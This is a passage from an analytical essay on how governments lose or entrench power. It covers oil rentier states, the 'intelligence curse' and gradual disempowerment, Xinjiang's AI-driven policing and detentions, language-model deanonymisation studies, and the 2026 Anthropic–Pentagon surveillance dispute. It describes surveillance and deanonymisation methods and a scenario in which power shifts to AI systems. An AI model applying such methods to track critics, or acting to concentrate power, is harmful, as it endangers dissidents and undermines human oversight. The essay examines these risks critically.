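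How quickly a new government can repair the damage evidently depends on the size of its majority as well as on how far the country fell. But a government that can act quickly also has fewer checks on it. Polish voters elected the presidents who obstructed Tusk, and the presidential veto is a real limit on his government that Magyar does not face in Hungary.

### Does recovery become less likely with time or depth?

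U-turns happen about five years after a decline begins, partly because of how V-Dem defines them. If a country settles into stable autocracy for more than five years and then democratises, V-Dem records a separate episode of democratisation rather than a U-turn, as in Ghana. The timing therefore does not by itself show that a society has only a short time to recover. The Gambia lost its democracy in a coup in 1994 and began to regain it after an election in 2016. Its score on the liberal index has since risen by 0.41, more than that of any other country now democratising without a U-turn. In Montenegro, an election in 2020 ended nearly three decades of rule by one party.

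A proper test of whether recovery becomes less likely with time would follow every democracy from the year it broke down and record what share of the remaining autocracies recovers each year. Nord and Lindberg say that 54% of breakdowns since 1994 ended in a U-turn. If that share recovered within ten years, and the chance of recovery were constant, it would be about 7.5% a year, and 21% would still be autocracies after 20 years and 10% after 30. A much larger remainder would suggest that recovery does become less likely, although it could also mean that the fragile autocracies had fallen early and only the sturdier ones remained.

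Kaufman's list of 24 backsliding democracies allows a rough check. Twelve became electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections but not fair ones. Voters have since removed Orbán in Hungary, and V-Dem counts Benin, Bolivia and Zambia among its current U-turns. India, Nicaragua, the Philippines, Serbia, Turkey and Venezuela were still electoral autocracies at the end of 2025. North Macedonia is close to the line, and Ukraine is at war. Regime age does not distinguish these groups. The decline in the Philippines began in about 2016, years after Hungary's, and has not reversed. Twelve countries are too few to rule out a gradual effect of time, but they show no sign of a cut-off in the first 15 years or so.

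How far power is centralised may matter more. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig found that, since 1789, regimes at intermediate levels of democracy have been more likely to break down than full autocracies or full democracies. This is consistent with the most centralised regimes being hard to escape, although an intermediate regime can also break down into something worse. U-turns add little evidence on this, because the most closed countries can't make one. According to the 2024 study, North Korea and Eritrea have never been free enough to fall substantially, so they have no decline to reverse.

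Hungary is also a weak test of extreme centralisation, because Orbán's opponents could campaign in every village and he left office when they won. A ruler who cancels elections or invents the results cannot be voted out. The number of closed autocracies, which do not hold meaningful multiparty elections for national power, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

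## Rulers who do not need their people's work: oil states and automated economies

Several of today's closed autocracies, including Saudi Arabia and Qatar, are monarchies that depend on oil and gas exports, which few of their citizens help to produce. Political scientists have debated for decades whether such income keeps rulers in power. Some writers on AI expect automation to give other governments income that also requires little work from their citizens.

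### How oil income frees a ruler

In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy defined a rentier state as one whose government receives large payments directly from abroad. As Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he observed that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, which leaves it freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

Governments usually depend on their people for work and taxes, which gives the people some power over them. In Europe, rulers' need for taxes helped create representative assemblies. Oil weakens this dependence, because a government that sells oil needs only a small workforce to produce it and can do without the consent or skills of most citizens.

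Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes three ways rulers can use oil money. They can buy support, as Mexico's ruling party did during the oil boom of the 1970s. They can pay for repression, as the Republic of Congo's government did in the 1990s when it trained a special presidential guard. They can also stop independent business groups and associations from forming. The link between taxes and representation is more disputed. John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that rulers account for their spending. Heavy taxes there led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

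Some oil-rich autocrats look after their people anyway. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face credible threats of revolt. If so, a ruler with plenty of oil money and no fear of revolt would have little reason to share the money.

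### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross tested the claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's score on a ten-point democracy scale with its fuel exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and the country's previous score. He estimated that a country with fuel exports worth 45% of its economy, about the level of Kuwait or Nigeria, would score roughly 1.6 points lower than a similar country with none. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for all differences between countries that don't change over time.

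Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused their criticism on that weakness. A country with weak institutions might depend on oil and be autocratic without the oil having caused the autocracy. They therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, greater reliance was associated with less democracy in eight, more democracy in 19, and neither in 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse, and perhaps even a resource blessing.

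Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Many of the 53 countries had become more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil had done so faster. The long time span also hid a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies dominated the industry. Governments then nationalised the oilfields or renegotiated their contracts, and the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The table shows a country's chance of becoming a democracy in a given year, by the value of its oil and gas production.

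| Period | Under $100 per person | Over $100 per person | Over $500 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, the average wait for democracy would be 27 years in countries without much oil, 64 years in those with it and 135 years in the major producers. Oil income seems to have slowed recovery a great deal but not made it impossible.

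These are raw rates, and more careful estimates are less dramatic. Adding $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect of oil changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy over time within autocratic producers. They also admit they cannot prove that the shift of profits to governments was the cause.

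Smith and Waldner doubt that oil has a general effect. Latin American oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, as did Indonesia and Mexico at the end of the century. They argue that the resource curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the smallest of these reflect survivorship bias, because a tiny monarchy without oil might not have survived as a separate country and so would be missing from the comparison. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, judged the evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable to be robust.

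Both sides accept that the Gulf monarchies stayed autocratic. They are a closer comparison for the argument about AI than countries with modest oil industries, because that argument concerns governments with very large incomes. But the Gulf states also share a region and a form of government, so nobody can say how much of their stability comes from oil.

Iran shows that money alone is not enough to keep a ruler in power. The Shah spent much of his oil income on the military but, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol noted, did not rule in alliance with any independent social class, so he had few allies when the protests came. Strikes by oil workers in late 1978 also cut off much of his income, which showed that even an oil state depended on the workers who pumped the oil.

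### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, yet the country is one of the world's most secure democracies. It has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, over $300,000 for each inhabitant. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had already been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press.

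Norway alone cannot show that good institutions made the difference, because it is unlike countries such as Congo in too many other ways, as a reader's comment on *The Intelligence Curse* points out. But the argument also rests on several studies, cited by Andersen and Ross, in which oil kept autocracies from democratising but had no average effect on countries that were already democracies.

The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants, whose influence had come from the rulers' need for their money. Norwegians also had elections and courts, and Norway remained a democracy after its oil boom. But its government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians as soldiers and officials, so its case does not show that a democracy would survive if the government no longer needed its people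 for anything.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine expect AGI to resemble oil more than the steam engine, which made workers more productive. A few companies and states would control it and could earn enormous sums without employing many people. Governments that lived on taxes from those companies would lose the incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. They expect it to be worse than the similar problem in oil states because oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

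*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting, but also simply by being needed. That need gave states a reason to educate people and extend political rights, even in autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan before they democratised.

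As AI takes over more work, both kinds of influence would weaken. A company that kept its human staff on principle would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs. AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying against rules that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible, and that much of the power might end up with AI systems rather than any group of people.

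Strikes could lose their force well before AI replaces anyone. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $400 a day and earns $250, so the employer loses $150 a day in profit during a strike. If AI could do the same job for $300, the employer could use it during the strike and still make $100, so the strike would cost only $50 a day. The worker would lose two-thirds of their bargaining power despite still being cheaper than AI. If the price of AI fell to $250, the same as the worker's wage, the strike would cost the employer nothing.

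### Ownership, competition and votes

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil protected autocrats only after governments took control of the profits. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so the better comparison may be with the oil industry of the 1950s. A government could rely as little on its people's work as an oil state does if it nationalised AI companies or lived on taxes from them. Countries without such companies might lose the tax on wages and get nothing to replace it.

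AI companies also face more competition than oil exporters, which kept prices high by colluding. An AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, and if several companies sell similar systems, much of the gain will go to their customers. But this would not restore workers' bargaining power, because the gain would still go to businesses and to the owners of land, energy and chips, whom a government could tax. Competition would also offer little protection if one country or company outgrew the rest of the world.

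The most hopeful difference is that automation will reach many countries while their people can still vote. Before employers and governments stop needing their work, voters could demand a share of AI profits, as Norwegians receive a share of oil profits. Drago and Laine reply that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay everyone an income might fall behind countries that did not.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people who expect to lose their jobs and influence will organise, and that the conflict could slow or reverse the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance, but argues that AI's growing influence over politics and culture would undermine it. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but not to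 expect it to succeed. Like the generals in Svolik's model, the public would have its best chance early on, while employers and governments still needed it.

### How much automation would be enough

A government would cross the capability threshold for this function when it could outlast an indefinite general strike by its citizens. It would need industries that could supply enough revenue, electricity, food and weapons without their labour. Machines would not have to replace all of that labour, since foreigners who cannot vote already do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

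The share of the economy that would have to run without citizens' labour depends on what the regime has to pay for and how much of those industries' income it can take. The table shows this share if control alone costs 5% of the country's output, and if control plus generous benefits costs 20%.

| What the regime pays for | If it takes 20% of the income | If it takes 50% | If it takes 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
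| Control only | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Control and benefits | 100% | 40% | 20% |

The figures are invented, but they show that the threshold could be far below full automation, especially for a regime willing to leave its people poor. They also depend on the police and army obeying.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They think the curse will be taking hold when the share of revenue from AI and similar companies approaches the share from oil in Norway (30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). Governments depend on workers even for much of the 11.5%, because most companies would stop making profits if their staff walked out.

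Labour's share of output is another rough guide. In the third quarter of 2026, workers' pay and benefits made up 53.0% of US business output outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had earlier reported an even lower share, 52.8%, for the second quarter. It must since have revised that figure upwards, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

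That is a fall of about 0.4 percentage points a year. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an official data series, shows the share falling by 1.6% over the past year, or about 0.9 points. Even at that faster pace, the share would take more than 30 years to reach 25%. Much of the decline also has little to do with AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long fall to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing only recently.

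The remaining 47% of output goes to owners, but producing it still takes workers, and most of it would disappear in a general strike. American businesses used slightly more hours of work in the third quarter than in the second. Goldman Sachs analysts think AI could affect 25% of work hours and displace 6–7% of jobs, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). If total pay fell by the same 6–7% and none of the displaced workers found new jobs, labour's share would still be nearly 50%. By these measures the United States is a long way from the threshold.

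The statistics might give little warning of it, though. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The striking worker in the earlier example also lost most of their bargaining power while their job and pay stayed the same. Long strikes would be a more direct test. If ports, power stations and data centres kept running for months after their staff walked out, a government could ignore a general strike even if most people still had jobs.

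## Surveillance with narrow AI: China's facial recognition and the Xinjiang system

Even a government that could ignore a general strike would want to find the people organising against it. China's police have used AI for this on a large scale since the mid-2010s. They began with narrow AI, software that does one kind of task, such as matching a face on camera to a photograph in a database. Their record shows how much a state can do with limited AI and many officials.

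### The platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in the north-west, is home to most of China's nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. In 2009 Uyghurs rioted in the regional capital, Urumqi, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority. Uyghur attackers killed dozens more civilians in several cities from 2013. The government responded by treating much of ordinary religious and family life as a threat, and it interned people in camps for political indoctrination. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites credible estimates of up to a million detainees. Officials chose many of them with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system built by a state-owned military contractor.

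The platform ties information to each resident's national identity number. It tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles using checkpoints, cameras that can sometimes recognise faces, and devices that pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) lists vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal records as further sources. Officials enter much of the rest by hand when they visit homes. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), they even record whether people use the front or back door.

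Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials use and had a Berlin security company reverse engineer it. The app lists 36 types of person who need special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Much of the platform seems to run on simple if-then rules. For example, if a car's driver is not its registered owner, an officer must investigate. Using more electricity than normal, staying abroad too long or using someone else's phone also triggers an alert. An official then visits the person, asks questions and records whether the answers seem suspicious. Human Rights Watch could not inspect the central computers, which may use more elaborate methods.

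Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which includes the reasons for their detention. One woman was detained for receiving four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. Others were detained for studying the Quran without permission, for repeatedly switching off their phones, or simply because officials considered them untrustworthy. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in only about a tenth of cases, and accused none of those people of violence.

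Leaked police bulletins, published in 2019 by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, show how quickly officials acted. In one week of June 2017 the platform produced 24,412 names. Police interned 15,683 of them and formally arrested another 706, about two-thirds in total. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that the names came from just four areas of southern Xinjiang, and that officials judged that almost everyone the platform flagged deserved detention. Police couldn't find some of the others, and some had died and other people were using their identity cards. The Chinese government calls the documents fabrications and the camps vocational training centres, and credits its measures with ending terrorist attacks in the region.

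A government that is willing to detain innocent people can use very inaccurate predictions. In a region of one million people where 1,000 are organising resistance, a crude rule might flag 80% of the organisers and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 50,750 people, of whom only 800, or about one in 63, would be organisers. No fair court could convict anyone on such evidence, but a government that interned everyone flagged would remove four-fifths of the organisers and frighten the rest of the population.

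### The officials behind the alerts

The platform created a lot of work for people. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, counted 90,866 security jobs advertised in Xinjiang between August 2016 and July 2017, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, call the build-up unprecedented. Their conservative estimate, cited in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan*, is that the region had 478 police and other security staff per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 nationally.

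Civilians did much of the watching. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 people from government offices and state companies to visit households, and Human Rights Watch later put the number of officials sent into the region at more than a million. That is about one official for every 13 Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, compared with one Stasi officer or informer for every 59 East Germans. The comparison is rough because both totals include people who did this work part-time, but AI had clearly not replaced human watchers. Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang*, which summarises Australian research, says that officials have used the platform to assign millions of investigations. An unexpected visitor to a Uyghur home can be enough to prompt an investigation.

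The app also monitors the officials who use it. It logs their location when they file a report, scores their performance and lets superiors check whether they have finished their tasks. Officials who fell short risked detention themselves, especially if they belonged to an ethnic minority. Such technology can reduce a ruler's need for loyal subordinates by making reluctant ones easier to supervise.

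### Does facial recognition prevent unrest?

Xinjiang is an extreme case. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition across China as a whole. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 sales to police and other security agencies. In one, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

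The economists first examined whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But fast-growing cities might have both more unrest and bigger police budgets, so the economists used the weather to predict unrest. On days when people elsewhere in China were protesting, local thunder, rain and wind helped predict whether unrest broke out in a given place, and such weather should not otherwise affect police purchases. Unrest predicted in this way led to a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

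It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of the technology. Beraja and colleagues compared how different prefectures responded to weather that usually goes with unrest. The effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller in prefectures that had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, and at least half smaller in those that also had more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought.

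This is reasonable evidence that facial recognition suppresses some unrest, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, as the margin of error around the reduction of a quarter runs from almost nothing to about a half. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The data also depend on news reports, so if police who were good at surveillance were also good at silencing reporters, they would appear to have prevented unrest they had only concealed. But Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which worry censors to different degrees, so concealment probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

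Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and gave more of their new recruits desk jobs instead of patrols. The technology seems to have replaced some police work in ordinary Chinese cities, whereas in Xinjiang it came with a huge expansion of the police workforce.

### How repression and innovation feed each other

The firms gained too. Facial-recognition software improves when developers have more images to train it on, and police hold a great many. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years these firms had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Some of the new products were for commercial customers such as shops. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though few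 Chinese firms export such software. They did better than firms that won other government contracts in similarly troubled places, so having the state as a customer does not fully explain the gain. Firms that won no contracts did not seem to suffer.

These findings describe a feedback loop. Unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, and their contracts give firms the money and data to improve it. Better systems help police contain the next unrest, and firms can also sell these systems to other governments. A failed protest therefore leaves the police better equipped for the next one, which raises people's thresholds for joining it.

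If facial recognition reduces unrest, however, it also removes one of the reasons to buy more, which would slow the loop. The industry would then need police who buy as a precaution, or enough commercial customers to pay for further research. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They note that other features of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful company, could outweigh the benefits to innovation. Their data cover local unrest, so they are weak evidence on whether the Communist Party could survive a national crisis.

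### Ordinary AI in six countries

Limited AI has also been useful for repression outside China. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in countries from the United States to China. It follows each one through ten stages, from the original idea and the purchase of equipment to testing, oversight and present use, to look for features that make authoritarian practices easier.

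| System | Where officials or police use it | Purpose | What made abuse easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading number plates | Vague reasons for searches, informal sharing of data |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Patchy rules, wide police discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, in a trial | Detecting welfare fraud | More false alarms for people who were not Dutch |
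| Lavender | Gaza, by the Israeli military | Proposing military targets | Loose criteria, a 10% error rate, hurried checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Finding supposed security threats | Combined records, arbitrary signs of suspicion |
| Sfera | Moscow | Taking metro fares by facial recognition | Police access, a legal exemption for security agencies |

Sania and colleagues conclude that authoritarian uses of AI do not necessarily require highly accurate or advanced systems. Xinjiang's cameras use fairly advanced image recognition, but simple rules determined whom officials detained. By 2022, a fare-payment system in Moscow had helped police detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters ahead of major holidays, before anyone had started to demonstrate. The Israeli military says that its analysts verify the targets proposed by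 its Lavender system, but investigative reporters found that some analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male.

Six systems are too few to show how common such abuse is, especially as Sania and colleagues could include only systems with enough public documentation. Their comparison shows that repression doesn't require advanced AI, but advanced AI could still add to it. They left the question of which features protect people to later research. Amsterdam's experience suggests that published test results may be one. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. They did so after audits found bias, and they could point to tests in which it did worse than the existing method. China has published no results from its trials in Xinjiang.

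AI was therefore capable enough for targeted repression, meaning the control of a chosen group, by 2017 at the latest. The remaining limit was organisation, because the government needed records it could combine, officials to answer the alerts and buildings to hold the detainees. At the pace of that week in June 2017, police would have needed about 14 months to detain a million people. One official told Human Rights Watch that the first centres ran out of room and the authorities built new ones. Surveillance also still depended on willing people, and AI was a long way from replacing them. Few governments could have sent a million officials into people's homes, though many could have bought similar cameras and software.

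### Can a feared ruler trust the data?

Some political scientists think that repression will spoil the information AI depends on. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts make this case in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), as do Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). People who fear punishment hide what they think, and officials who fear their superiors hide bad news. Censors delete much of the criticism that remains. AI trained on data from such a society will have little evidence of the discontent its ruler most needs to know about.

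Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Suppose that 20% of people oppose the government but only one opponent in ten ever says so online. A system that learns from 10,000 people will find 200 open opponents and estimate opposition at 2%. Using data from ten million people would give the same estimate with a smaller margin of error. If harsher punishments then silence half of the open opponents, the estimate will fall to 1%, even if more people have come to hate the government.

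Such errors can reinforce themselves. Police records show whom the police suspected, so a system trained on these records sends officers back to the same people, and the officers' new reports seem to confirm the prediction. In democracies, elections, courts and a free press expose some of these mistakes. An autocrat has fewer ways to discover them and may trust a computer more than a nervous official. Farrell, Newman and Wallace fear that AI will make autocrats more dangerous by leading them to act boldly on false beliefs.

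Some evidence from Xinjiang supports this argument. The official who described the crowded centres also said that quotas had led officers to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and to accuse them of extremism. Later, tired officials asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. A system trained on these records would reflect quotas and fatigue more than extremism. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the flimsy reasons on the Aksu list.

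The argument is weaker when the police want to know what people do, because an autocrat who misjudges the public mood may still know exactly who attended a protest. A Uyghur could hide an opinion, but it was much harder to hide a journey, a phone call or a face, and the police treated switching off a phone as suspicious. Bad data also matters little to a ruler who doesn't mind detaining the wrong people. The results of Beraja and colleagues also weaken the argument, since facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in a heavily censored country.

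### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, by the official count. Much of the city had been in lockdown for over three months under the government's zero-Covid policy, and many people believed that barriers had trapped the victims or delayed the fire engines. Residents protested the next day. Protests then spread to Shanghai, Beijing and more than a dozen other cities, where many people held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. In Shanghai some protesters called for Xi Jinping and the Communist Party to step down.

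The authorities had unusually detailed data at the time, because people had to scan health codes on their phones to enter buildings and use public transport. That June, officials in Zhengzhou had turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop bank customers from gathering to demand their frozen savings. These tools did not stop the November protests from spreading. Nobody outside the leadership knows what reports the leaders received. The leaders may have been badly informed, as Yang and Roberts would expect, or may have known about the anger and underestimated it.

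The police were much more effective once people had gathered. They used phone location data to trace people who had been near the protests, including some who had covered their faces, and they stopped passers-by to look for foreign apps on their phones. They detained an unknown number of people, and the street protests largely ended within a week. On 7 December the government dropped most of its zero-Covid rules, but it accepted no new limits on its power. It is hard to say how much the protests contributed to the policy change, because the virus was already spreading despite the lockdowns and the economy was suffering.

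Most of those who marched in Urumqi appear to have been Han Chinese, although the victims of the fire were reportedly Uyghurs. Uyghurs had also lived through the lockdown, but they had far more to fear from the police. The system in Xinjiang seems to have deterred the group it targeted without stopping others from protesting. Watching all 1.4 billion people in China as closely, with one official for every 13 people, would take more than 100 million officials, unless software such as language models could do much of their work.

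## Reading everyone's messages: language models and the 2026 dispute over domestic surveillance

Much of the work of Xinjiang's officials was reading records, asking questions and writing reports. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the reading and much of the writing. Earlier software could search messages for listed words or chart who phoned whom, but a person still had to work out what a message meant. A search for "protest" would miss "Bring the cake to Anna's at six, the whole choir is coming". Given Anna's other messages as well, a language model might detect that the choir never sings and that all its members signed the same petition. It could also summarise a year of her messages in a paragraph, or list everyone in her town who seems to be planning a strike.

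In early 2026 this ability became the subject of a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

### Identifying anonymous authors

Many people who criticise a government online use a false name, and they are safe partly because nobody has time to work out who they are. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to guess personal details such as where each user lived and what they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and using models cost roughly a hundredth as much as using people.

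Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues went further in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and tried to identify the writers. An AI agent with web access, costing a few dollars per person, correctly named about two-thirds of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. In other tests, language models looked for accounts that belonged to the same person. They found up to 68% of the true matches, and about nine in ten of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none.

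The researchers could check their answers only for accounts whose owners they could already identify, such as Hacker News users who had linked to a profile under their real name. People who try hard to stay anonymous are presumably harder to find, and so is one person among a whole country. But a government may have phone registrations and internet records that the researchers lacked. At $4 a person, trying this on 300 million people would cost $1.2 billion.

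### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department asked in autumn 2025 for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

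Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that the law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. He offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing, but would not accept an additional ban set by a company. DW reported that Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, also called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military had no interest in it. Anthropic replied that under the Department's proposed wording, the Department could have disregarded the safeguards at will.

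The Department had a reasonable argument that the government should decide, since voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the government, argued that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The law professor Dorf, in *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, thought that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. He still thought Anthropic had sound reasons to want an explicit ban.

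On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that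 the majority held this to include a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now call any contractor a security risk for enforcing restrictions that officials dislike.

The Pentagon's ban on Claude therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposes it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Neither ruling in the Anthropic dispute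 depended on whether mass surveillance with AI would be legal.

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for the risks of AI-driven concentration of power. Anthropic refused to help, as officials have sometimes done, but its refusal had little practical effect. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and its rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. The California court also found that Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

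### Why data that anyone can buy matters

The Department could call mass surveillance illegal while Anthropic called some of it legal, partly because American law treats the same information differently depending on how the government gets it. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. But many apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell those records. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, told the appeals court that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026, and attached brief).

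The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, said in a 2021 memo that it did not read *Carpenter* as applying to data it buys. Under a 2016 Pentagon manual, anything the public can buy counts as publicly available information. An agency that followed these rules could hold records of the movements of millions of Americans and sincerely deny breaking the law.

The negotiations seem to have failed partly over such data. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* quotes a press report that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Michael later complained on a podcast that Anthropic had not wanted the Department to "bulk collect public information", according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push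 for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes an OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, as saying the Department had not asked OpenAI to support this kind of analysis. Both accounts could be true, since the Department negotiated with the two companies separately.

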